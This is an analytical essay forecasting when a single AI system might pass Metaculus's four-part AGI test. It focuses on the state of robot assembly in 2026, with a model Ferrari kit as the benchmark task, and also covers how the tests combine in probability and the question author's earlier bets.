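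Real steps differ in difficulty, and a few dozen hard ones could determine how often the robot finishes the car. Suppose 650 of the 700 steps are simple and succeed 99.99% of the time, while 50 steps with tubes, belts and tight fits succeed 95% of the time. Without retries, the robot finishes about 7% of its cars. If its success on those 50 steps rises to 99%, it finishes about 57%, with no improvement on the others.

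Retrying is also least useful on steps that can't be undone. A robot can remove a screw and drive it again, but it can't lengthen a tube that it has cut too short. It would have to measure before it cuts, test each fit before applying glue, and stop when a part resists.

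## How close have robots come to that assembly by the end of 2026?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have shown a robot building the Ferrari kit or anything close to it. The nearest published result is in *FurnitureVLA* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), where two robot arms assembled an IKEA chair in 6 of 15 attempts. The researchers had trained the system on 100 demonstrations with the same chair, and they had put magnets in the screw holes so that the arms didn't have to drive any screws.

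Robots do much better at short jobs. Companies report success rates of 99% at folding boxes or packing phones, and at a trade show in August 2026 a robot drove screws with a power tool. These results are relevant because building the car is largely a series of short jobs, but the robot has to do hundreds of different ones in a row and work them out from a booklet.

### How a robot learns a task

Most factory robots follow a script. *Where autonomy works*, Epoch AI's early 2026 review of robots' abilities, gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on thousands of car frames. This works because every frame arrives in the same place. A script would work badly for the model Ferrari, because thin tubes never lie in quite the same position twice.

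Many developers now use vision-language-action models for more varied work. These neural networks take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. In Ma and colleagues' system, the images come from cameras in front of the table, behind it and on the robot's wrists, and the instruction is a short phrase telling the robot, for example, to grasp a part, align it and insert it. For each arm, the model outputs seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its angle and one for how far it is open. It predicts 50 sets of these numbers at a time, at ten sets a second, but the arms carry out only the first 5 to 25 before the model takes in new images and predicts again.

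The model learns these movements from demonstrations. A person controls the arms remotely, here with a virtual-reality system that tracks their hands, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts the model until it makes similar movements in similar situations.

Developers usually train a robot model on a large and varied collection of recordings, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the task they want. *GEN-1*, an April 2026 announcement by the robotics company Generalist, describes a model whose general training used over half a million hours of recordings, made by people wearing cheap sensors while they worked with their hands. Generalist then needed only about an hour of robot data for each new task. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a similar approach offered as a service, in which customers upload their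 own data, fine-tune the company's latest model for their application and run it over the internet. In October 2026, getting good results from a "general-purpose" robot model still usually meant training it on the specific task.

A robot arm trained to copy demonstrations may drift slightly off course into a position that no demonstration covered. Its next movement is then a little worse, and the errors grow, which makes long tasks disproportionately hard. To address this, Ma and colleagues divided the assembly of each piece of furniture into stages and had the model estimate its progress through the current stage, from 0 to 1. When the estimate stays high, the system moves on to the next instruction. In simulation, the average success rate on three pieces of furniture was 80%, up from 48% when the same model was trained on whole builds.

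A planner, usually a large language model, can also break a job into stages and send each one to the part of the system that moves the arms. According to Epoch AI, Figure, which makes humanoid robots, has connected OpenAI's models to its robots for this kind of work. Whether such a pair would count as one "unified" system under the Metaculus criteria depends on how specialised its parts are.

Robots can improve further through practice, using reinforcement learning, which favours the movements that led to success. Generalist credits learning from experience with helping its robots work faster than the people who demonstrated the tasks. Robots can also practise in simulation, where failures do little harm, and demonstrations can be simulated too. Ma and colleagues used a motion-planning program to generate 500 simulated demonstrations for each piece of furniture.

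Simulators are poor at the physics that matters most in assembly. The one Ma and colleagues used couldn't join two parts while running, so whenever a part came close enough to its target, the software artificially held it in the right place. They also left out screws, partly because screwing is hard to simulate. A robot can therefore practise positioning a bracket in simulation much more easily than tightening the screw that holds it.

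### Building a chair, in 2018 and in 2026

Before any of these models existed, a two-armed robot had assembled the frame of an IKEA STEFAN chair, in a study that a team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore published in April 2018. The robot took about 20 minutes and followed about 50 steps, according to Scientific American, and it fitted most of the pieces together without human help. Axios' *Robot builds IKEA chair, almost autonomously* (2018) reports that the team had scattered the pieces at random within the robot's reach.

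However, the researchers first gave the robot a description of how the chair's pieces fit together (Bach, 2018, *Watch a Robot Complete Your Most Frustrating Task*), and their program planned the movements from that. The robot did not learn how to build the chair from IKEA's leaflet. Such a system could build one chair very well and still be unable to build another until somebody had described it.

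The 2026 robot assembles an IVAR chair in seven stages and about two and a half minutes of movement, which is no longer than earlier assemblies. Unlike before, nobody had to program the robot's skills by hand, so researchers can teach it a new piece of furniture by recording demonstrations. When it had a poor grip on the seat, it sometimes let go, adjusted and tried again. Ma and colleagues think it learned this from similar corrections in the demonstrations.

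In 15 attempts on the real chair, the robot failed three times at the first stage and once or twice more at most later stages, finishing six chairs (40%). When the researchers tested each stage separately, starting from a chair correctly assembled up to that point, the robot succeeded 67% to 87% of the time. If stages failed independently at those rates, it would finish only about 17% of chairs. With 15 trials of each kind, luck could explain much of the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the 40% runs from about 20% to 64%.

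A robot that finishes all seven stages of a task 40% of the time succeeds at each stage about 88% of the time. At that rate, it would get through the 112 stages of the Ferrari kit about once in two million attempts. This is only a rough indication of how far robots are from building the kit, since some stages are trivial and a better robot would retry the ones it failed.

The chair was also much easier to assemble than it looks. The magnets pulled a part into place from as far as 1 cm away, though an error of 1.5 cm or a tilt of 10 degrees made it fall off. Each part started within 3 cm of a standard position. The magnets also removed the need for screwing, which Ma and colleagues describe as a separate and more challenging problem. Without training on the furniture, the general model assembled none of the three pieces in their simulations.

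Epoch AI set a standard closer to what Barnett seems to have had in mind. The robot must assemble a piece of furniture comparable to an IKEA dressing table, including the screws, without having trained on that furniture model, and take no more than four times as long as an average person. Epoch AI placed this task in its lowest category, "early research stage", because robots had done only parts of it. Its closest example was a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, that held shelf planks in place while a person drove the screws. The chair assembly came a few months later, but it wouldn't obviously change the rating, because it involved no screws and no unfamiliar furniture.

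### Following a manual

The best evidence on whether AI systems can build from a picture manual comes from *JARVIS* (2026), an October 2026 benchmark of LEGO assembly run entirely in simulation. The AI system controls a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper, which faces a partly built model and some loose bricks. It gets pictures of the next steps but no written instructions. The system looks at the table through a camera, writes a short program that moves the arm, checks the result and continues.

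The researchers tested nine language and vision models on 50 tasks, each of which required adding between 1 and 29 bricks. They scored each attempt out of 100 based on how close the bricks ended up to their proper positions and how many were in roughly the right place, with a small penalty for slowness. DeepSeek-V4.1 had the highest overall score, 17.39, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 17.13 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 17.04.

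A system can score points without finishing anything, so these scores are not success rates. A brick counted as in "roughly the right place" if it was within 5 cm of its target, or about six LEGO studs, a margin that only a very careless person would miss. The low scores therefore mean that the systems often failed to move the right brick even to the right area.

Scores also fell quickly as tasks got longer. On tasks that started with fewer than 30 bricks in place, three of the best models had an average score of 40 when the robot had to add one or two bricks, and 18 when it had to add three to five. When it had to add six or more to a structure that already had at least 79 bricks, the average was 4.

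Some failures came from misreading the manual. In a separate test with no robot movement, the researchers asked eight models to work out from the pictures which brick went where. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, identified 65 of 259 steps. Giving the models exact three-dimensional information about the scene made their position estimates much more accurate, but it didn't consistently help them identify more steps. Gemini 3 Pro's error, for instance, fell from 78 mm to 17 mm.

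The leading systems of late 2026 would probably do better. The nine models in JARVIS include none of the strongest ones released since the spring, and general models are improving at this kind of work. In a test by Anthropic, chat models with no robotics training controlled a variety of robots. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest composite score, 0.115, and the newer Claude Mythos Preview had the highest, 0.389. Even a model that read every picture correctly would need a robot that could carry out the steps.

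Other projects give the robot the information in a form other than a manual. In September 2025 a person built a small LEGO structure in front of Generalist's robot, and the robot built a copy. *The Robots Build Now, Too* describes this as needing sub-millimetre precision, and LEGO bricks do have to line up that closely before they press together. The company gave the robot no special instructions, but a finished example is much easier to follow than a booklet of photographs, especially when the structure has only a few bricks.

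Robots can also work from a computer-aided design (CAD) file, the exact digital model that engineers use to design a product. Fabrica, a two-armed system described by Autodesk Research, uses such a file to work out a possible order for the parts, which arm should hold the object, and where to grip it, without any demonstrations. The Metaculus criterion requires instructions that a person could read, so a CAD file alone shouldn't count. But developers might be able to combine the two approaches by having one model turn the photographs into a three-dimensional plan and a program like Fabrica's carry it out.

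Researchers have made some progress on the first half of that. For *AssemblyBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 2,789 synthetic industrial objects with illustrated manuals and trained a model to predict the order of assembly and the path each part should take. The model also receives the exact shape of every part, which a robot with a newly opened kit wouldn't have. According to the JARVIS researchers, an earlier system called Manual2Skill went from a furniture manual to real execution of the assembly, using a learned method to estimate where each part goes. But they note that most work of this kind either stops before the robot moves or relies on hand-built control programs.

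Robots can struggle with even a single spoken instruction if it affects the order of the steps. Ralls's *Picturing the outcome may help robots follow instructions* describes a test at Seoul National University in which a robot arm stacked four cubes in a colour order that the instruction specified. The best system, which the researchers had tuned for each job beforehand, succeeded 68.5% of the time. A rival model from NVIDIA was the best at stacking the cubes in any order, but succeeded only 42% of the time when the order mattered.

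### Screws, plugs and tubes

The trade-show robot came from the Chinese company Galaxea, which showed it assembling parts of another robot at the 2026 World Robot Conference. Gao (2026) reports in *毫米级精密操作，全球首个机器人组装机器人现场展示* that it picked centimetre-scale screws from among other parts, placed them in narrow holes, switched to a power tool, lined it up and tightened the screws while keeping the pressure steady. That sequence includes most of the skills a hobbyist uses to fit a screw.

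The report gives no success rate. The screws were larger than the smallest in the Ferrari kit, and nothing suggests that the robot had to tell similar types of screw apart or adjust how tightly it fastened each one. Gao says reinforcement learning, combined with a general robot model, made the work over 30% faster.

Plugging in connectors is perhaps the most advanced of these skills. Epoch AI describes a study in which a robot inserted four kinds of computer connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds each. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer and unplugged them. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that humanoid robots plug connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. That claim is the most relevant to the car, because the connectors are on flexible cables that twist and sag.

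In all these cases, the socket was easy to reach. Epoch AI found no robot that had connected the cables inside a PC case, where space is tight and it is hard to see. A half-finished model Ferrari engine has the same problems, and its parts are smaller.

Robots have also inserted other small objects. Physical Intelligence's robot has opened a lockbox and a door with a key, at about a fifth of human speed. SkildAI's robot put earphones in their charging case, where magnets probably helped. A ByteDance system threaded shoelaces through eyelets with an 83% success rate, also at about a fifth of human speed. Lacing is the closest of these to fitting fuel lines, but a shoelace has a stiff tip, and a missed eyelet does no damage. None of the demonstrations showed a robot succeeding with a different lock, case or shoe.

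### Short jobs repeated, and familiar jobs in new places

The most reliable robots repeat a single job. Generalist's robots have folded boxes and serviced robot vacuum cleaners over 200 times in a row without help, packed phones over 100 times and packed blocks over 1,800 times. The company's GEN-1 model has an average success rate of 99% on such tasks, up from 64% for its previous model, GEN-0.

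Those two averages seem to come from only three tasks. GEN-0 scored 50% on vacuum cleaners, 81% on boxes and 62% on phones, which average 64%. Generalist also acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%. A robot that failed 3% of the time would succeed 100 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so such a streak is good evidence of reliability, but it is weaker evidence if the company chose the best of several streaks.

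The job most like building a model kit is sorting car parts into sets, which GEN-1 did for an hour without help. The parts included small washers. When the robot knocked one loose, it sometimes put the washer down and picked it up again, or pushed it partway into a slot to get a better hold. A robot building the Ferrari would need this kind of improvisation. Sorting parts is still easier than assembling them, because a part that is slightly crooked in its tray does no harm.

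By the end of the year, a few robots had worked through whole shifts. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* reports a claim by the French company Gobano Robotics that its robot folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with 99.5% success, at 68% of a human worker's pace. This is a short task repeated many times, so a mistake with one towel doesn't affect the next. Assembling a model kit is a single long task, in which a pin badly seated early on can stop a panel from closing many hours later.

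The success rate drops when robots leave familiar surroundings. In September 2026 Figure published results for Helix 2.5, a model that controlled a humanoid robot in 30 homes it had not visited before. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed, and it completed the whole task in 56% of trials. A similar model without general training on recordings of human behaviour managed 9%, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Both models had trained on these three kinds of chore elsewhere, so the trials tested them on new places and objects, not new tasks. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that nobody outside the company has reviewed its results.

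Physical Intelligence has shown a different sort of transfer, between robots. Its π0.7 model folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms after learning to fold only on smaller, cheaper ones, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). This would help in moving a skill to a robot with better hands, but it doesn't show that the model could do a task it had never practised on any robot.

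The table brings together the cases that come closest to the car, in one respect or another.

| Date | Who | Task | Parts or steps | Autonomous? | Trained on that very task? | Source of instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2018 | Nanyang, as reported by Scientific American | Frame of an IKEA chair | About 50 steps | Mostly | Programmed for it | Researchers' description | Not given |
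| Sep 2025 | Generalist | Copy a small LEGO structure | A few bricks | Yes, by its own account | Practised LEGO building; the company mentions no engineering for the task | A finished example | Not given |
| By early 2026 | Berkeley, as reported by Epoch AI | Position planks for an IKEA shelf | One type of plank | No, a person drove the screws | Apparently | Not given | Not given |
| Apr 2026 | Generalist | Fold boxes, pack phones, service vacuum cleaners | One short job, repeated | Yes, by its own account | Yes, about an hour of data each | Learned in training | 99% |
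| Jul 2026 | Ma and colleagues | IKEA chair, magnets for screws | 7 stages | Yes | Yes, 100 demonstrations | A short phrase for each stage | 40% of 15 |
| Aug 2026 | Galaxea, as reported by Gao | Insert and tighten screws in a robot | Not given | Yes, by its own account | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Sep 2026 | Figure, as reported by Market Business News | Chores in 30 unfamiliar homes | Many steps, nothing to assemble | Yes, by its own account | Yes, in other places | Learned in training | 56% |
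| Oct 2026 | *JARVIS* | LEGO, in simulation only | 1 to 29 bricks | Yes | No | Picture manual | Best score 17 out of 100, with partial credit |

Systems that had trained on their exact task succeeded between 40% and 99% of the time, depending mostly on how long the task was. The only test in which systems had a manual and no training on the task had by far the lowest score, and it didn't use real bricks.

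### What a company video can hide

Much of what the public knows about robots comes from videos made by the companies that sell them. The most serious question about any such video is whether a person was controlling the robot. 1X's Neo, a home robot that customers can order for $20,000, does chores partly under the control of a person in a virtual-reality headset. The company is open about this, and owners can book an expert to supervise difficult jobs remotely. A video of Neo folding a shirt would look much the same whether or not a person was controlling it.

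Many videos also play faster than real time. Physical Intelligence labels a clip in its October announcement as running at double speed. SkildAI changed the playback speed during its earphone video, so Epoch AI could only estimate that the robot was at least three times slower than a person. The Metaculus test has no time limit, so a slow robot could still pass, but sped-up video makes hesitation and fumbling harder to see.

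A video also doesn't show how many attempts were left out. For example, Xiaomi released sped-up footage of two humanoid robots working an eight-hour shift in its car factory, moving side covers for the centre console from baskets to racks. Webtekno's *Xiaomi Fabrikasında Bir İlk* notes that the company didn't disclose how many covers the robots moved or how often they made mistakes. In the video, one of the humanoids drops a cover, and a wheeled robot comes to pick it up. Showing this failure makes the footage more credible, but a viewer still can't work out an error rate from it.

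The setting can also make a task easier for robots. Assembly Magazine describes another job at the Xiaomi factory, in which humanoid robots took nuts from an automatic feeder and put them on a fixture that held them in position for tightening. Both devices make sense in a factory, but the car test would arguably rule out a fixture made for one kit. Epoch AI also suspects that many demonstrations depend on people resetting the scene between attempts and on a narrow choice of objects.

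Videos are better evidence when they are uncut or run at normal speed. Figure has released an uncut hour of a humanoid sorting packages on a conveyor belt, and Generalist's main clips run at normal speed for long stretches. A convincing recording of the car assembly would show the whole build unedited, with the operators and any remote-control equipment in view, and would come with a count of failed attempts.

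Laboratory papers report their methods, failures and success rates, but often from few trials. In Ma and colleagues' test on the real chair, two more successes would have raised the rate from 40% to 53%. PhAIL, a public leaderboard that the cloud-computing company Nebius helped to found, compares robot models on identical real equipment, but its task is moving items from one bin to another. No comparable public test of long assembly tasks seems to exist.

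### Is the hand or the model the main limit?

Roboticists disagree about why robots are still clumsy. Some mainly blame the hardware. Most research arms end in a two-fingered gripper with little or no sense of touch, and no program could thread a fuel line onto a pin the robot can neither see nor feel. Others think the hardware is mostly good enough and that robots lack a model that can control it well. The car criterion lets developers choose "appropriate actuators", so it matters whether good enough hands already exist.

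The case for the hardware starts with touch, which a robot needs once its gripper hides a small part from the cameras. The person who set a challenge for humanoid robots was impressed that Physical Intelligence's robot could turn a key at all without force sensing. Generalist says that people who control robot arms remotely usually can't feel what the arms touch, so they work slowly and awkwardly, and a model that learns from them copies those habits. Its wearable sensors are meant to avoid this by recording people who use their own hands.

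Anthropic's tests of chat models also support the view that the body matters. A model's score depended as much on the robot it was controlling, and on the type of commands it could give, as on which model it was. Similarly, in the JARVIS simulations, the average score of the nine models nearly doubled, from 7.88 to 14.71, when ready-made skills for grasping and placing bricks replaced basic movement commands. The arm and the models stayed the same, so this is evidence about how the models were connected to the arm, not about the hand.

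The best evidence that hands aren't the main limit in some tasks comes from experiments that change the model but not the robot. In Generalist's box-folding test, a model with no general training succeeded 13% of the time, GEN-0 81% and GEN-1 99%. Figure's 9% and 56% also came from comparing a model without general training to one with it. Ma and colleagues raised their success rate in simulation from 48% to 80% by training the same network differently.

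Ma and colleagues' operators built the IVAR chair many times by remote control, using the same arms and grippers that later failed in 9 of 15 attempts under the model's control. The hardware was capable of the task, so the failures must have come from the model or the camera images it received. In simulation, removing the camera behind the table cut the average success rate from 80% to 47%, and using lower-resolution images cut it to 60%.

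These results don't settle the question for the car, because boxes and chairs are large and tolerate imprecise handling. The AI model seems to be the main limit on tasks that people can already do by remote control, but nobody seems to have tried the Ferrari kit that way, though the experiment would be cheap. If a skilled operator with the best available robot hands couldn't fit the 13 fuel lines or start the smallest screws, a better model wouldn't help until the hands improved. If the operator could, the hardware would be good enough for the test, however slow the work was.

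My own guess is no use here, but the evidence leans towards both being limits at this scale.

Touch probably matters more for a 1.7 mm screw than for a chair leg, and researchers are only beginning to measure how much it helps. In June 2026, Daimon Robotics and Galbot launched RobOmni, a benchmark for measuring this, according to Robotics 24/7.

### The abilities still missing

The first obstacle is the time it takes to teach a robot a long task. Ma and colleagues' 100 demonstrations of the chair total roughly four hours of movement, if each took about as long as the robot's own build. A person needs very roughly 25 to 60 hours to build the Ferrari, so 100 demonstrations of the whole kit would take at least 2,500 hours, and far longer if given by remote control. A developer could pay for that, but a robot that had learned the kit this way would look like the specialised system that Barnett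 wanted to exclude. A qualifying robot would more plausibly learn general skills, such as driving screws and routing tubes, and combine them by following the booklet. No published system has done this with a real kit of any size.

Robots would also have to handle flexible parts in a crowded space. The closest results are plugging in a battery cable and lacing a shoe, but both are easier than routing the engine's leads and fuel lines.

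Robots also fall short in adjusting their force to suit each joint. Galaxea's robot held a steady pressure while it tightened its screws, but nobody has reported a robot that can tell from the resistance whether a screw is cutting its thread, is fully in or is the wrong type.

Robots are better at correcting a poor grip than at finding and undoing an earlier mistake. In a JARVIS experiment, researchers disturbed the assembly in 25 tasks to see whether the system could recover. The average score rose only from 54.7 to 55.1, with improvement on 8 of the tasks. Letting the models reflect on a failed attempt and try again didn't reliably help either, and in several cases scores were lower than without reflection. A summary of lessons from other tasks helped a little, raising Gemini 3 Pro's score, for instance, from 17.1 to 18.6.

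Finally, a robot's skills have to work when its surroundings change. The challenge author told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that reliability and safety were the biggest remaining bottleneck, and that even impressive results might not hold up on a different table under different lighting. The car test is easier than a home in this respect, since developers can choose the room, the table and the lamps, and can try as often as they like. But the model car changes with every part the robot adds, and by the last booklet it looks nothing like it did at the start.

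## Which test is keeping the question open?

The car test may not be what keeps the question open, even though AI systems are furthest from passing it. One system has to pass all four tests, so an easier test can also delay the question's resolution, especially if nobody runs it. How much each test matters depends on how likely a system is to pass it by a given date, and on whether the tests tend to be passed at around the same time.

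### The arithmetic of a joint condition

The chance that a system will have passed all four tests by a given date can't be higher than the chance for the least likely test. If there is a 50% chance that a robot will have built the car by then, the chance for all four is at most 50%. If the tests were independent, meaning that success on one didn't change the chance of success on the others, the chance of passing all four would be the product of the four separate chances.

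These figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that by some future date the chance of passing is 100% for the exam, 98% for programming, 70% for the conversation and 50% for the car. If the tests are independent, the joint chance is 1 × 0.98 × 0.70 × 0.50, or 34%. If instead any system that can build the car can also pass the other tests, the joint chance is 50%.

| Tests required (invented figures) | If independent | If fully dependent |
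|---|---|---|
| All four | 34% | 50% |
| All except the car | 69% | 70% |
| All except the conversation | 49% | 50% |
| All except programming | 35% | 50% |

If the tests are independent, dropping the car test doubles the joint chance of passing, and dropping the conversation test adds 15 percentage points. If the tests are fully dependent, dropping the conversation test adds nothing. Two forecasters who agree on the chance for each test can therefore disagree about whether the conversation test affects the joint chance.

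The example also shows why forecasting only the hardest test is a mistake. On the date when the car test has a 50% chance of having been passed, the chance that all the tests have been passed is only 34% if they are independent, so the median date for the whole question must be later than the median for the car test.

The least likely test also won't necessarily be the last one met. If the conversation and car tests are independent, the chance that only the conversation test has been met by the date is 0.70 × 0.50, or 35%, and the chance that only the car test has been met is 0.30 × 0.50, or 15%. So if exactly one of the two is still unmet, there is a 70% chance that it is the car test.

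The joint chance could also be lower than it would be if the tests were independent. If the failures never overlapped, the chances of failing (0%, 2%, 30% and 50%) would add up to 82%, leaving a joint chance of 18%. Something a little like this could happen if the companies with the best robots neglected conversation. It is more likely that a system that passes one test will have a better chance on the others, because better general models should improve results on all of them. If a system that can build the car has an 85% chance of passing the conversation test, instead of 70%, the joint chance is about 42%.

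### Unable, undemonstrated or untried

A test can be open because no system can pass it, because a system could pass but nobody has published the result, or because nobody has tried. The four tests differ in this respect.

| Test | Could a leading system pass in late 2026? | Published result that qualifies? | Has anyone tried the full test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Programming | Probably, if faulty test cases don't cost it too much | No | Apparently not with the leading models |
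| Conversation | Perhaps against ordinary judges, probably not against specialists | No | Apparently not at two hours with pictures and sound |
| Car | Almost certainly not | No | Apparently not |

The date the question asks for can't come until a system has every ability the tests require. A missing score matters less, because it can be supplied afterwards, and the developers or the committee can vouch for an ability that nobody has tested in public. If a robot built the car in 2031 and its developers ran the APPS problems a week later, the programming test would have delayed the answer by a week at most.

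If only direct demonstrations count, three tests are open rather than two, because no published score reaches 90% on the interview-level programming problems. But programming is the easiest of the three to settle, and a company that had passed the other tests would be very unlikely to leave it undone.

A near miss caused by the faulty test cases could be more awkward for a committee than no score, because the committee could no longer assume that a system that does well in programming contests would pass an old benchmark.

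### The case for the car

The main argument for the car as the binding test (the one that systems will meet last) is that systems lack the ability to pass it, which better paperwork or a sympathetic committee wouldn't change. Two robot arms that finish a chair in 6 of 15 attempts, with magnets in place of screws, are far from being able to assemble a kit with hundreds of steps and dozens of thin tubes.

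Forecasts about similar work also suggest a wait of several years. In June 2026, the median of 19 forecasters on Metaculus's question *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was 13 August 2030. The page lists the need for millimetre-scale precision with several components at once as a reason for delay, and standardised components as a reason for faster progress. The Ferrari model requires the same precision, but most of its parts are unique to the kit.

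However, that question is about robots that people can buy, which usually come well after the first laboratory demonstration. The car test needs only one success, with any hardware and at any speed. A laboratory could therefore build the car before anyone sells a robot that assembles computers, even though the car is probably harder to build.

In February 2025, the Metaculus median for Barnett's stricter Turing test, which uses expert judges, was 16 months earlier than the median for the strong question. If forecasters expected a harder version of the conversation test to be passed first, they must have had another reason for the strong question's later date, and the car test is the obvious candidate. The gap is only rough evidence, because the two questions had different forecasters and a joint condition tends to have a later median than any of its parts, as in the example above.

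How long the car test remains unmet may depend on why robots are clumsy. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, one participant leans towards blaming robots' cognitive abilities more than their bodies, and thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. If cognition is the main limit, robots with existing hands might pass the test soon after general models improve enough. If the hands are the problem, the date depends on engineering that has little to do with language models, and the car test is more independent of the other three.

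### The case for the conversation

The conversation test may stay open because nobody runs it. Developers routinely score their models on exams and programming problems, and many companies would pay for a robot that can drive screws and route cables. Few developers have a commercial reason to find out whether their model can pose as a human for two hours, and some have reasons not to build one that can.

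Forecasters raised a similar worry about another set of tests in 2022. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 80 forecasters with strong track records ("superforecasters") and 89 experts about long-term risks. One question was almost a copy of the strong question, but it replaced the model car with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game that the system had to learn in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

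Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, quotes the teams' reasons. One team pointed out that probably no developer would aim for exactly these four abilities, so the world might have to wait for a much more capable system that acquired them as a by-product. Even then, its developer might not make it a priority to prove that the system could win the game. Another team noted that if researchers simply chose a different game, the question might never resolve. The same objection applies to a two-hour Turing test.

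The 70% in the invented example could be the product of, for example, a 90% chance that a capable system exists and a 78% chance that someone then shows it. Progress in AI pushes the 90% towards 100%, but it doesn't necessarily raise the 78%. If the 78% never rose, the question would have at least a 22% chance of never resolving. The strong question's forecasters gave only 1.7% to dates after 2199, so they evidently expected that somebody would run the test or that one of the other routes would make it unnecessary.

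*Montezuma's Revenge* also stays the same from year to year, whereas judges can learn. A model that fools the judges of 2027 might fail against later judges who have read how it did so.

These arguments show that the conversation test could be the last to be passed, but they are weaker than they look. The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor already includes a two-hour text test, and a company whose robot had just built the car would have a strong reason to pay for a larger one.

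The car test therefore seems more likely to be passed last. A leading model might pass the conversation test today with a good persona and ordinary judges, and its developers could train it further for the purpose. No similar preparation would let a current robot build the Ferrari. The order could reverse if Metaculus's administrators insisted on expert judges, or if robots improved much faster than they have so far.

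The 2022 tournament suggests that the robot test was not the only thing making forecasters cautious. Its question had no robot test, yet the superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so the dates are outdated, but their reasons are still relevant. One team expected AI to pass the exam and programming tests first, and thought meeting every condition together was much harder. Another thought the Metaculus question was harder than the tournament's, and that Metaculus forecasters were underestimating how hard it is for one system to generalise across several tasks.

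### Is "unified" a fifth test?

The unified clause addresses that team's concern and is in effect a fifth condition, so it can lower the joint chance further. A 70% chance that some model passes the conversation and a 50% chance that some robot builds the car aren't enough to calculate the chance that one system does both. Suppose there is an 80% chance that whatever builds the car also counts as a single system with the other three abilities. The invented joint chance then falls from 34% to 27% under independence, and from 50% to 40% under full dependence.

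Manifold's text of the clause gives a progress report during assembly as one example. Robot developers mostly combine language and movement in one of two ways, and each makes the clause difficult to meet for a different reason.

In one design, a language model directs the robot by sending commands to a separate controller, roughly as in Figure's work with OpenAI's models. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, released in April 2026, specialises in reasoning about physical scenes and could fill the same role. Metaculus lists the model among the reasons to expect computer-building robots sooner.

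A language model in this position could probably give the progress report, because it would have chosen the next stage itself and could name the parts in view. It would be much worse at explaining a movement. If the arm pulled a fuel line off its pin, the language model would have only the camera images to go on. But the clause doesn't require an account of movements, and the harder issue for this design is still whether the controller is too specialised.

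In the other design, developers train a language model further to output movements, which makes it a vision-language-action model. The system looks unified because one network handles vision, text and movement. But training on movements can erode the network's other abilities, and developers often start from a small language model so that the robot can react quickly. Such a network would be unlikely to score 90% on MMLU, let alone pass the conversation test.

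It might also have trouble reporting its progress. The furniture model from Ma and colleagues tracks its progress only as a number. A few lines of code could turn 0.7 into "nearly finished", but the system would hardly be explaining itself. A larger network that kept its ability to use language could describe its work while doing it. That description might not match what actually caused its movements, but a judge could check the simpler claims by looking at the table.

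Nobody seems to have published a demonstration of either design answering questions about a kit while building it. Such questions would be easy to add to an assembly test. Halfway through, a judge could ask the system what it was holding in its left gripper and which stage it had reached.

Having only one network isn't enough either. A company could train a single network on exam questions, programming problems, human-sounding chat and Ferrari kits, and it might be useless for anything else. The clause seems to rule this out, but the criteria include no fifth task to expose it. The best protection is probably the conversation, because judges can raise any subject they like. One of the tournament teams similarly wrote that an adversarial Turing test would presumably detect a failure of generality.

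The clause is less of an obstacle than it was in 2022, when one team had to cite DeepMind's Gato, a single network trained on many kinds of task, as evidence that unified AI was possible. General chat models now take exams, write programs and hold conversations without a separate version for each. Such a model still has to be joined to a robot's movements, but a robot that builds the car from a booklet would already need something close to a general language model to read it. The clause will probably matter only if a robot builds the car by a narrower method, such as a program written for that one kit. The question could then stay open for a while after the robot had succeeded.

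### What the question's author expected

Barnett's own bets give some evidence of which abilities he thought would take longest. In April 2022, he and Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, offered to bet up to $1,000 against a post on the forum LessWrong. The post gave a chance of more than 30% that AI systems would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would happen in time.

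One person took the bet for 1 January 2026 at even odds, with $500 on each side. Another took the version for 1 January 2030, in which Barnett and Besiroglu risked $500 to win $1,500. Those odds are favourable if the chance of winning is above 25%, so Barnett could offer the bet without thinking the milestones were decades away. He said soon afterwards that he expected to lose it. He argued that AI could do very well on benchmarks long before it had much effect on the economy.

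Barnett conceded the bet in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December of that year, more than two years before the first deadline. In a comment on the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, someone who is apparently Barnett says he conceded because his timelines were too long and he hadn't noticed that past trends already pointed to a loss unless progress slowed a lot.

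He also reviewed each milestone. He had thought MATH, a collection of competition problems, was hard until he downloaded it and estimated that about 80% of the problems were routine. He had missed that programs could pass the APPS test cases without being correct. On the dishwashing robot, he still suspected that he and Besiroglu had been "fundamentally right".

The clearest result since then is on the olympiad milestone. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

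| Milestone in the 2022 bet | Met by the end of 2026? |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every MMLU subject | Not shown, and errors in the answer key make it nearly impossible |
| A training run using over 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices | Depends on outside estimates of the cost |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | Very probably, unless the bet's rule against training on test problems excludes the scores |
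| Over 80% on competition-level APPS problems, one submission each | No published score seems to show it |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes, in 2025 |
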